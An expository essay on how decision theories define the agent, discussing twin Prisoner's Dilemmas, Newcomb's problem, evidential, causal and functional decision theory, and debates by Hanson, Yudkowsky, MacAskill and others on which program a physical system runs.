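# What counts as the agent in decision theory, and whether it can be justified or must be taken as given

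## Decision problems and the two questions asked about them

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. In most versions, the agent should list the things it could do, work out how good the results of each would be on average, and pick the best. Since the late 1960s philosophers have argued over the second step, because "the results of an act" can be read in more than one way. They have given less attention to the agent itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses it only in one parenthesis, which defines an agent as an entity, usually an individual person, that can deliberate and act.

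For most choices that is enough. Nobody needs a theory of who is travelling in order to choose between the bus and a taxi. In a few cases, though, the advice changes with the answer, and the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma is the plainest of them. Two players sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must either cooperate or defect, and each cares only about their own payoff:

| | Your twin cooperates | Your twin defects |
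|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 for you, 3 for your twin | 0 for you, 5 for your twin |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for your twin | 1 for you, 1 for your twin |

This is an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, except that the players are copies of each other. They reason in the same way from the same considerations, and they know it.

Suppose "you" are the person in this room. Then the other player's choice is a circumstance you don't control, and defecting gives you a higher payoff whatever that choice is. You get 5 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Now suppose "you" are whatever the two players have in common, such as the reasoning that runs in both rooms. That reasoning leads both players to cooperate or both to defect, so the choice is between 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. The rooms and the payoffs are the same in both cases.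 *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, describes the same case with two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences. On that account, whether one robot controls both actions or only its own depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself".

### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem consists of a set of options, a set of possible states of the world, and an outcome, with a utility, for each pair of option and state. An option is something the agent can make true by choosing it. A state is a way the world might be that affects the outcome and that the agent does not control. An outcome is what the agent ends up with, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. In the twins case, the person in the room has two options, the states are the other player's two possible choices,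 and the outcomes are the four cells.

Probability here usually measures the agent's degree of belief. Utility measures how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, and it need not be money or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses an example to show why utility must do more than rank outcomes. Rain has a probability of 0.6. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5 in any weather, getting wet has 0, and walking dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the agent should take it. Changing the three utilities to 4, 2 and 8 keeps their order but alters the distances between them. Taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the agent should leave it.

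By convention the states form a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, and so do the options. The same encyclopedia entry adds that no state may rule out any act. The twin case challenges this second convention. If both players are runs of one deterministic program on the same input, the cell in which you defect and your twin cooperates is impossible. Anyone who draws the four-cell table has therefore already treated the players as two separate choosers. The definition of a state also requires some idea of what the agent is, because states are facts outside the agent's control.

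### Three calculations for the twins

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells the agent to choose the option whose being chosen would be the best news. It weights the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Here A is an option, S ranges over the states, and P(S | A) is the probability of S assuming the agent does A. Perfect twins are certain to make the same choice, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 1. Under EDT, you should therefore cooperate.

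The likeness does not have to be perfect. If your twin matches your choice with probability q, whichever choice you make, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is worth more whenever q is above 5/7, about 71%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.4.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the option that can be expected to cause the best results. The theory has several formulations. One of them, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1981 and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out, uses "dependency hypotheses". Each of these is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. The formula is:

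EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

K ranges over the dependency hypotheses. The act no longer appears inside the probability, because doing A cannot affect which of these hypotheses is true. For the twins, only two hypotheses matter, that the other player cooperates whatever you do and that the other player defects whatever you do. If the first has probability p, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is worth 1 + p more, so it is better for every value of p. Two players who follow CDT therefore both defect and get 1 each.

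Under the program-based theories (timeless, updateless and functional decision theory), the agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it runs. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put the agent's question as "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?" They illustrate the idea with two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Similarly, if the agent supposes that its reasoning concludes "cooperate", it must suppose that the same reasoning concludes this in both rooms. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 1, so the agent cooperates even though it counts only its own payoff.

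EDT and the program-based theories agree about the twins, but for different reasons, and they can disagree when no copy of the agent is involved. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so EDT in its plain form advises against it, although some refined versions do not. CDT permits smoking because it does no harm. Functional decision theory also permits it, because the lesion does not run or model the agent's decision procedure, so a different output would not change the lesion. However, functional decision theory requires the agent to reason about what would follow if a fixed mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no settled method for doing this, and they consider that gap their theory's main drawback compared with CDT.

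Most of the literature on these disputes starts from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, then under EDT taking only the opaque box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. EDT and the program-based theories therefore recommend taking only the opaque box. CDT recommends taking both, which yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains.

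The twins face the same puzzle. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. One good way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of them in a replica of their situation and watch, and each prisoner serves as such a replica for the other. Even a poor replica is enough. With a thousand and a million dollars at stake, EDT and CDT recommend different choices once the agent judges the replica to be right more than 50.05% of the time. Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the players are, since one player's choice does not affect what the other does.

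The quarrel is only partly about what the agent is. EDT recommends cooperation while still treating the agent as one person in one room. It adds only that this person's choice is evidence about somebody else's. So a theorist can accept the cooperative verdict without accepting that "you" are in both rooms. The contrast between CDT and the program-based theories comes closer to being about the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe it as a difference in what the agent imagines changing, which is a physical act in CDT and the output of a function in the program-based theories.

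### Two questions

In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a theory of how agents ought to act also needs a theory of what an agent is. He raised this as a difficulty for the program-based theories, because one physical system can count as running many different programs. If the advice is to choose the output of your program, and the advice varies with which program is yours, then the theory seems to need an account of what the agent is.

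Does every decision theory start from an undefended division of the world into agent and surroundings, and into the events and variables the theory works on? If so, Hanson's complaint is not a special problem for the program-based theories. CDT has its own version of the problem, because it takes the agent to be "the person in this room", an answer so familiar that people rarely argue for it.

These questions can have different answers. A theory might rely on a division it does not defend and still not need a theory of agents, because the division could be an exogenous input, something the theory needs but does not itself supply. Decision theory already takes people's wants as given, and largely does the same with their prior probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory requires the structure of logical dependence as an input, just as CDT requires causal structure. Perhaps the agent is another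 such input. But wants and prior beliefs belong to an agent, and the agent's boundary determines whose they are, so it is less clear whose input the boundary itself could be.

A normative theory needs an answer more than a descriptive theory does. A descriptive theory tries to say how people actually choose, so it can use whatever conception of themselves people have. If a soldier thinks as a member of a unit, that thought helps to explain what the soldier does, whether or not it is correct. A normative theory says how people ought to choose. When two conceptions of the agent lead to opposite advice, it must either favour one or make its advice conditional, as in "if you are this, do that". Conditional advice is coherent, but it is not much use to a player who wants to know which button to press.

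"What is the agent?" also combines two questions that need different arguments. The first is about identity at a time, or where the agent ends, which could be at the skin, at some part of the brain, or at the edge of a computation that may be running in several places at once. The case of the twins is an example of this question. The second is about identity over time, or which later person is the agent. Nearly every decision problem relies on some answer to it, because the agent chooses now and someone receives the payoff later. In most lives the answer is obvious, but philosophers have described cases of fission, in which one person is succeeded by two with equal claims to be that person.

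Identity over time can also matter in less exotic cases. In one that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and will give them a lift only if they will pay a thousand dollars on reaching the city. The driver is very good at detecting lies. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing more by paying, so both CDT and EDT advise against it. A traveller who can foresee this cannot honestly promise to pay, and so is left in the desert. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against both theories. The forum essay *You’re Not One “You”* replies that such criticisms assume one continuous agent when there may be several distinct agents at different times. On that view, the traveller in the city may be choosing well, even though an earlier agent is worse off as a result.

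Anyone who says that one of these views of the agent is justified might mean any of four things:

- The view is true to the facts. There is a fact about what the agent is, and the view gets it right, whether or not believing it does anyone any good.
- The view produces good results. Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case for functional decision theory mainly on this ground, since agents who follow it end up with more of what they want across a range of problems. To extend the argument from a decision theory to a view of the agent, one has to say whose results count.
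- The view is a requirement for acting at all. Perhaps nobody can deliberate without treating something as their own to settle. That would show that an agent must draw a boundary somewhere, which is a good deal less than showing where.
- The view is stable under the agent's own reflection: an agent who holds it, and thinks it through, would not want to give it up. Yudkowsky and Soares apply a test of this kind to decision theories and find that CDT fails, because it advises its followers to stop using it for future problems when they get the chance. Some causal decision theorists accept that result and deny that it is a fault.

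## Which program a decision-maker is

The program-based theories all depend on the phrase "the computation you run". Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, gives his version of the rule: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The rule extends to every other place where the same computation runs, such as a copy in another room or a predictor's simulation. The rule can guide a choice only if "the computation you run" refers to something definite, and Robin Hanson argued in "What Program Are You?" that it does not. He posted the piece on the forum LessWrong on 12 October 2009, according to GreaterWrong (2009), a mirror of the forum.

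### Hanson's argument

Hanson's argument has three premises: program-based theories tell an agent to choose as if it controlled the output of its program, any physical object can be split into a program and data in many ways, and different splits lead to different advice. If these premises are true, the theories give no definite advice until someone chooses a split, and they contain no rule for choosing one.

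A machine that charges tax at 20% of income illustrates the claim about splitting objects. It can be described as a program that takes two pieces of data, a rate and an income, and multiplies them, or as a program that takes only an income and charges 20% of it. Both descriptions fit every bill the machine prints as long as the rate stays at 20%.

Two results in the theory of computation generalize this point. Stephen Kleene proved that for any program f with two inputs, and any value a, there is a program fₐ with that value built in, so that fₐ(y) = f(a, y) for every y. This moves a from the data into the program. Alan Turing had already shown how to move a program into the data. His universal machine U takes a description of any other machine f as part of its input and imitates f, so that U(f, y) = f(y).

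Hanson described two extreme ways to divide a physical object into program and data. The first treats the laws of physics as the program, which every object runs, and the arrangement of an object's particles and fields as its data. On this view, you should choose as if you controlled the actions of every physical object. The second treats each distinct physical state as its own program, with no data. You should then choose as if you controlled only your exact physical state, since even a twin with one atom out of place runs a different program.

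The physics end of the range is less alarming if an agent sets only what its program returns on the data it actually has. An agent whose program is the laws of physics then controls only things in exactly its own physical state, because everything else gives those laws different data, and the two extremes agree. It controls every object only if it sets how its program responds to all possible data. In later versions of updateless theory, the agent does this by choosing a complete policy, which is a response to each input it might receive.

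Hanson does not need the extremes, in any case. Two reasonable splits that lead to different advice would be enough.

### Two machines that share a routine

Suppose two machines play the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Both use the same decision routine, R, but their memories differ because one spent the past year sorting mail and the other spent it forecasting the weather. R does not use these memories in this game.

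If the program is R, both machines run the same program and its output determines both choices, so both cooperate and get 3. If the program is R together with the memory, the machines run different programs. Each then treats the other's choice as outside its control, so both defect and get 1, even though the machines are physically the same in both analyses.

One program-based theory can avoid the problem in this example. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced updateless decision theory, splits the agent into its source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data. The agent must choose the output Y that S returns on X. Dai treats the universe as a larger program that calls S at certain points, and the agent picks the output that makes this larger program run as the agent would most like. In the machines' game, the larger program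 calls the routine R twice, once with each machine's memory. R(a) is what R returns with the mail machine's memory, and R(b) is what it returns with the weather machine's.

The mail machine sets R(a). Whether this also affects R(b) depends on what Dai calls logical consequences. If some other routine always returns the same output as S, then choosing the output of S also affects every program that uses the other routine. "R with the mail memory" and "R with the weather memory" always return the same output, because R ignores memory. An agent that can work this out will cooperate under either split, so the example is a problem only for an agent that stops reasoning before it reaches this conclusion.

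The example becomes harder if memory matters a little. Suppose R searches the memory for a record of a past betrayal and reverses its answer if it finds one. Each machine assigns a 20% chance to exactly one of the two memories holding such a record, and so an 80% chance to the other machine matching its choice. As with imperfect twins, cooperating has the higher expected value only if the chance of a match is above about 71%, so each machine should cooperate. If the chance of a mismatch is 40%, each should defect.

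Asking whether the other machine runs "my program" no longer helps much. Each machine needs the probability that the other's output will match its own, supposing its own output is a particular one. That probability is easy to find here because we fully know how R works. It would be much harder to find for two programs by different engineers, or for two people who went to the same school.

### Proposals for drawing the line

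Several commenters on Hanson's post tried to say which split between program and data is right. One counted as program everything that the agent fully controls and can hold constant across all the situations in the problem, and everything else as data. In ordinary game theory, the program is a complete strategy that the player memorises beforehand, and the data are whatever the player observes during the game. When a company deals with a market, the program is everything that determines the company's conduct. If the company's internal politics matter, the boundary shrinks to one person, and if that person is worried about procrastinating, the boundary falls within their mind. The commenter concluded that whether something is program or data depends on how one reasons about it and is not a property of the thing itself.

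This is a fair description of how people set up decision problems, but it doesn't work as a rule for choosing between splits, because it assumes an answer to the disputed question of how far the agent's control extends. What is "constant across all the situations" depends on which situations are on the list, and writing the list requires already deciding whether the other machine is "me". If the list covers only what might happen to the mail machine, that machine's memory never changes and so belongs to the program. If the list also includes being the weather machine, the memory varies and counts as data.

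Another commenter tried to narrow the range with two criteria. Behaviour belongs to the data if a crash-test dummy in your place would behave the same way. For example, a person pushed off a cliff accelerates at 32 feet per second squared, but not because they are running a suicidal program. Behaviour belongs to the program if you write down a plan and then use your muscles to carry it out. These criteria rule out treating the laws of physics as your program, since falling would then be something your program does. They don't settle whether the program is R or R with its memory, because a dummy would neither cooperate nor defect.

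Another suggestion was that the theories are for agents that people design, and that the designer will already have divided the agent into program and data. Someone objected that many programming languages draw no line between code and data, and that a universal machine has to treat some of its input as a program. The division also seems irrelevant to what an agent ought to do. If two engineers build physically identical machines, but one files a table of numbers under "code" and the other under "settings", it is hard to see why the filing should affect what either machine ought to do.

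Some other commenters wanted to take the split as given, much as decision theory does with prior probabilities. Others denied that the problem is specific to program-based theories. Neither reply identifies a correct split, and Yudkowsky replied that the agent does not need one.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Hanson by writing out the formula that a timeless decision theorist maximises:

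argmax over A of Σ U(O) × P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

A ranges over the available actions and O over the outcomes. U(O) is the utility of an outcome, and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, then that would be so". The agent finds the action for which the sum is largest. "This computation" refers to the formula itself, not to the agent's whole brain. Yudkowsky compared the self-reference to the logician Kurt Gödel's method for building mathematical statements that refer to themselves. On this account, the one fact at issue is a mathematical one about which action the formula yields. The agent does not know it yet, just as you may not know what 17 × 23 is until you multiply. Yudkowsky therefore represents the decision-maker as a computational process in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a longer paper on the theory.

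He used a pocket calculator to explain why no choice of program is necessary. Suppose you know how the calculator's transistors fit together, you type 3 + 3, and the display shows 6. You can take this to mean that 3 + 3 = 6, that circuits of this design produce a 6 from these key presses, or merely that 3 + 3 is an even number. From each reading, you can infer something about what a similar calculator will show. You can infer more from some readings than from others, but if your reasoning is sound, the inferences can't contradict each other. You can therefore treat the calculator as carrying out a dozen computations at once, without having to decide which one it is really carrying out.

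This deals with the original machines. If "R with the mail memory" returns "cooperate", then R does too, and so the weather machine also cooperates. The split that seemed to recommend defection left out this valid inference. Yudkowsky accepted that agents may fail to recognise similar agents and that all of them will then do worse, but he blamed weak reasoning rather than a wrong choice of program.

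He asked for a specific case in which it matters which computation an agent takes itself to be, given that it may make any mathematical inference. A participant offered a Prisoner's Dilemma between two players who are not running exactly the same program on the same data, and asked whether one player should regard itself as controlling both choices or only its own. The participant added that nobody would need to answer this question if they knew how to infer the opponent's decision from their own. Yudkowsky replied that a bystander would face the same difficulty. Someone who watches two agents play, knows part of each one's source code, and learns what one of them chose must still work out what to infer about the other. The difficulty therefore belongs to a general theory of logical inference, which decision theory can use once it exists.

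That moves Hanson's question to another subject without answering it. The move would still be progress if the bystander and the player faced the same problem, since the bystander's is an ordinary question about evidence. There are two reasons to doubt that they do.

In the smoking lesion case, a bystander who learns that someone smokes should think it more likely that this person has the lesion. Under the program-based theories, the smoker should set that inference aside when deciding. The smoker therefore needs a narrower kind of inference than the bystander, one that follows logical connections and ignores merely statistical ones. Timeless decision theory tries to provide this by having the agent condition on the known starting state of its computation, so that outside influences on the decision no longer affect the inference. But specifying the starting state requires separating the computation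 from the data it starts with, the split Hanson asked about.

The other reason is that the bystander learns something true, namely that the calculator displayed 6, and sound inferences from a truth cannot conflict. A deliberating player supposes of each option in turn that the formula yields it. The formula yields only one, so the other suppositions are mathematically false, and sound reasoning from a falsehood can lead to contradictory conclusions.

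In the machines' game, suppose that R in fact returns "defect". Three statements are then true:

- R(a) = defect
- R(b) = defect
- R(a) = R(b), because R never consults the memory

Now suppose that R(a) = cooperate. We must then give up the first statement and at least one of the other two. If we drop R(b) = defect, the weather machine cooperates too, and cooperating is worth 3. If we drop R(a) = R(b), the weather machine still defects, and cooperating is worth 0. Logic does not settle which to drop. Someone who says that the program is R in effect keeps the equality, while someone who says that it is R with its memory keeps R(b) = defect. Hanson's question then becomes which mathematical truths to hold fixed while denying another.

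Yudkowsky's agent has a partial defence in that it has not yet worked out what R returns. If it knows that R(a) = R(b) but not that R(b) = defect, it can keep the equality without noticing any conflict. Its advice then depends on what it happens to have proved so far. A machine with time to spare might calculate R(b) before choosing.

Wolfgang Schwarz raises a general form of the difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that mathematicians who suppose a falsehood accept everything that follows from it, including contradictions. If agents reasoned this way about Newcomb's problem and supposed that their theory recommended taking both boxes, they would conclude that the opaque box is empty, that it contains a million dollars and that it contains a round square. Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different answer to one decision problem changes the answer to another.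 If it does, the theory will sometimes recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

Schwarz himself reads "this computation" very broadly. On his reading, the agent supposes that functional decision theory itself recommends a particular act, and so that everyone who follows the theory chooses accordingly. In his example, a man deciding whether to have children knows that having them would make his life miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. The theory therefore advises him to have children, although nothing he does now can affect whether he was born.

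Yudkowsky could read the formula more narrowly, as taking the agent's utilities, probabilities and available actions as inputs. He agreed in the thread that one can see it this way. If the father's inputs differed from the son's, supposing a particular answer for the son need not change the father's. But Yudkowsky also held that it should not matter whether one sees the formula this way, and in Schwarz's example it may matter a good deal. Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose something that could be true, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option". That would avoid impossible suppositions, but one would still have to say which other agents are of that kind.

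Yudkowsky recognised some of these problems himself. If you observed a copy of your decision process choosing an action, you could infer that this action had the highest expected utility. But if you drew the same inference when merely supposing that the process chose it, every option would look best as soon as you considered it. He suggested either separating deductions about physical events from deductions within the agent's own reasoning, or giving logical facts something like a causal order, so that you could change a conclusion without changing what led to it. He had not worked out either idea. He also left open what to do about agents that can only approximate the formula, as any human must. For them, "this computation" could mean the formula or the approximation, which may have different outputs.

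The theory of inference that Yudkowsky hoped to borrow has since made some progress. In comments on MacAskill (2019), *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the decision theory researcher Abram Demski pointed to logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He wrote that it had so far yielded a way of conditioning on an agent's output that is closer in spirit to EDT, but not the suppositions that functional decision theory needs. Some toy models, in which an agent treats as possible whatever it cannot prove impossible, do yield definite recommendations. Demski considered the general problem serious but thought rival theories would have to face it too. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) still allows that functional decision theory may be under-defined, and proposes replacing it with exactly defined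 variants.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

Hanson complained that one object runs many programs. The philosopher William MacAskill goes further and denies that there is any objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same program. He asks the reader to imagine an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that works identically, except that it shows a minus sign whenever the ordinary one doesn't, and vice versa. For 3 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 6 and the foreign one shows –6.

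If the minus sign means the same thing in that country as it does here, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then gives the negative of the answer, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If people there instead write a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the two run the same algorithm in different notations. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes here, and that no deeper fact determines which algorithm either one runs until somebody interprets its inputs and outputs.

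He applies this to Newcomb's problem. Even if the predictor simulates you in full detail, whether the simulation runs your algorithm depends on how one interprets its symbols. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box under one interpretation and both boxes under another, so its advice is arbitrary if the choice of interpretation is arbitrary.

One commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other in a way that preserves how they work. On this view, it does not matter whether they run "the same" algorithm, and we should use the interpretation that is relevant to the problem. If you decide in English to "one-box" and your simulation decides in French on "une boîte", you can still compare the results of the matching pairs of decisions.

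As an answer to the calculator example, this seems right to me as far as outputs go.

 

Suppose R returns 1 or 0. A wire in the mail machine's room turns 1 into "cooperate", while a wire in the weather machine's room turns 1 into "defect". Both machines run R and return the same digit, but they always take opposite actions, so one gets 5 and the other gets 0. Reinterpreting the digits doesn't change the actions or the payoffs. The agent needs to know how the two outputs vary together and what each one brings about, and the wiring determines both.

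MacAskill expects the problem with the calculators to arise for any account of when one process depends on another in the way functional decision theory requires. The two calculators' displays are correlated, but so are smoking and cancer in the lesion case. To treat the lesion differently from a predictor, Yudkowsky and Soares need a theory of when a physical process runs a procedure. Many such theories require only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, and a single process may allow a great many mappings. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to be isomorphic to your algorithm. Supposing that the algorithm had a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, and that change could outweigh the difference between taking one box and taking two.

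MacAskill also describes a series of cases between a lesion and a predictor. In the first, a physical condition causes both a tendency to take one box and the presence of the million. In each later case, the process that places the money is slightly more like someone who studies the agent and makes a prediction. At some point functional decision theory must switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

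Commenters replied that tiny changes often flip decisions. If the price of a hotel rises penny by penny, a traveller will eventually prefer the one next door. But the two hotels are almost equally good when the traveller switches. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, by contrast, taking one box is worth $979,000 more than taking both if the prediction depends on your computation, and $1,000 less if it doesn't. The hotel comparison works only if dependence comes in degrees. For instance, an agent might assign a probability to the hypothesis that a perfectly accurate predictor is running its computation. Taking one box is then better whenever that probability is above 0.1%, and the options are nearly equal close to that point. But an agent can be uncertain whether a process runs a computation only if there is a fact about whether it does, and MacAskill denies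 that there is.

Demski partly conceded the charge of indeterminacy. He called it a big challenge and agreed that a satisfactory account must not imply that every process runs a huge number of algorithms. But he noted that Bayesians already accept some indeterminacy, because they treat the probabilities in a decision problem as subjective. An agent's views about what depends logically on what could be subjective in the same way. He added that more indeterminacy is still worse than less.

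He also argued that he needs facts about computation for other purposes. In his view, whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are taking place in it, and anyone who denies that there are such facts has to give up computational theories of the mind. This argument should persuade only people who find those theories plausible, and even for them it supports less than decision theory needs. If a certain computation is enough for pain, an organism that runs it is in pain, whatever else it runs. But a decision-maker who runs many computations still has to know which of them to treat as its own.

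### When a physical system runs a program

Philosophers of mind argued over these facts well before the program-based theories existed. On the simplest account, a system runs a program if some mapping pairs its physical states with the program's states so that whenever the program moves from one state to the next, the system moves between the corresponding physical states.

Hilary Putnam showed how little this requires in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Take a program that alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock that sits in the sun for seven minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so label its states for the successive minutes s₁ to s₇. Now define "A" as being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as the program does. The same method works for any program that has a finite number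 of states and takes no input, so on the simple account the rock runs all such programs.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle drew the broader conclusion that observers assign computation to things rather than discovering it in their physics. He suggested that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would match the program's structure. If he is right about computation, MacAskill's objection succeeds completely, because an agent's program would depend on who is describing the agent.

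In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied to Putnam that a computer running a program would also have responded correctly if it had been in some other state, whereas Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. Chalmers therefore required the mapping to hold for states that the system never enters. He found that this was not enough, because a rock with a clock and a dial could still meet the requirement for any program without inputs. So he also required the program's states to have parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, and required the parts to affect one another as the program specifies. If a program's state has 100 parts that each take two values, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and the system must be disposed to behave correctly in all of them, which an ordinary rock or wall almost certainly is not.

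Chalmers's account gives the program-based theories much of what they need to answer MacAskill's objection. It makes it an objective matter whether a predictor's simulation has the same causal organisation as the agent, and part of the US economy would have that organisation only by an extraordinary coincidence. The account helps less against Hanson's objection, because a system running a complex computation also runs many simpler ones, which Chalmers accepted and did not regard as a defect. The mail machine runs both R and R with the mail memory built in, while the weather machine runs R but not R with the mail memory. These can all be objective facts without identifying one program as the machine's own. Having several programs does no harm if they all lead to the same advice. Yudkowsky expected that they would, but he could guarantee it only for inferences from what the formula actually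 yields.

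## What each decision theory assumes about how the world is divided

Hanson's complaint counts against program-based theories in particular only if it doesn't also apply to their rivals. In the 2009 thread, a commenter asked him whether CDT needs a theory of identity too, since somebody has to supply it with a set of possible choices. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma could identify with both players and list the four pairs of moves as options, instead of just two moves. CDT doesn't forbid this, though presumably no player does it. The commenter asked why it should be puzzling how much of the world an agent controls under a program-based theory but not under CDT.

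Another commenter argued more generally that every decision theory seems to start from a world that somebody has already divided into things with properties an agent can manipulate. It also needs criteria for when two things are the same and a way of sorting events so that payoffs can be assigned to them. The commenter doubted that a decision theory should have to supply any of this.

### Four pairs instead of two moves

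With the standard payoffs, the longer list looks like this:

| Option | Your payoff | Your twin's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| You cooperate, your twin defects | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| You defect, your twin cooperates | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each option settles both moves, so no uncertain states remain and EDT and CDT agree. If only your own payoff counts, both theories recommend that you defect and your twin cooperate, which gives you 5. If both payoffs count, they recommend that you both cooperate. If the players are exact copies, the two middle rows, where their moves differ, are impossible, and both theories recommend cooperation whether one payoff counts or both.

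The causal facts show what each candidate for the role of agent can do, but not which candidate is choosing. A causal decision theorist can object that an option must be something the agent can bring about, and that the four pairs of actions are therefore not options, since neither player can make the other cooperate. This assumes that the agent is a single player. The two players together can bring about any of the four pairs.

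If one person had an arm through the wall of each room and pressed a button with each hand, everybody would list four pairs of moves. Unlike with the twins, one brain moves both hands, so a causal decision theorist could say that an agent is whatever a single process of deliberation causally controls. This view is sensible and probably explains why the two-move list seems natural, but it is an addition to CDT, whose formula works equally well on either list.

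### Savage's states, consequences and acts

The statistician Leonard Savage gave modern decision theory its standard form in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The philosopher Johanna Thoma notes that decision theorists since Savage have usually described a problem with a matrix of states and outcomes. In her example, someone is deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. The boat's seaworthiness counts as a state only if the person can't change it, for instance by having the hull repaired.

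Savage distinguished states, consequences and acts. States are what the agent has beliefs about, consequences are what the agent wants or wants to avoid, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. He proved that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, then exactly one probability function on the states, together with a utility function on the consequences, represents the agent as maximising expected utility. The theorem derives beliefs and desires from preferences alone, but it requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to consequences, however strange. Daniel Herrmann examines this requirement in detail in *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023).

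The twins' game has two states (the other player cooperates or defects) and four possible payoffs for you, so there are 4² = 16 functions from states to payoffs. Only two of them are available in the game, but Savage's agent must rank all 16 as acts, including the one that gives you 5 whatever the other player does. With ten states and ten consequences, there are ten billion acts.

Many of these acts conflict with what the agent believes about the world. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey imagined an act that leads to nuclear war if a coin lands heads and to fine weather if it lands tails. To take it seriously, an agent would have to give up their ordinary beliefs about what causes wars and weather, which are among the beliefs the ranking is supposed to measure.

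Savage's agent also has no beliefs about what they will do, because the framework assigns probabilities to states, and acts are not states. The framework also doesn't represent how the agent finds out which acts are available. Herrmann compares the full ranking to a recipe for picking the highest-ranked act from any available set. In the twins' game, someone still has to specify which two of the 16 functions are the available acts.

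Someone also has to choose the states, and a bad choice leads to bad advice. Suppose a student is deciding whether to study for an exam:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 0 |
| Don't study | 10 | 1 |

Not studying is better by 1 in each column, so the student concludes that it is better whatever happens. The student's mistake is to ignore that studying raises the chance of passing. If that chance is 0.9 with studying and 0.2 without, studying has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1, and not studying has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8.

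The student could keep Savage's method and change the states. If studying never turns a pass into a fail, there is a 0.2 chance that the student would pass either way, a 0.7 chance that they would pass only by studying, and a 0.1 chance that they would fail either way. Studying doesn't affect which of these is true, and the expected values are again 8.1 and 2.8. But the student has to know how studying affects the result before drawing up the table.

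Schwarz's textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, presents the dispute between EDT and CDT as a disagreement about what kind of independence states must have from the acts. Both theories can use the same formula, in which each state has a single probability that applies to every act. EDT requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, meaning that the choice of act is no evidence about the state. CDT requires states that the acts do not causally affect.

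The twins' game shows how much depends on this. The usual states are the other player's two moves, and the usual table favours defection. But one can also sort the possibilities by whether the two players make the same choice:

| | Choices match | Choices differ |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | 5 |

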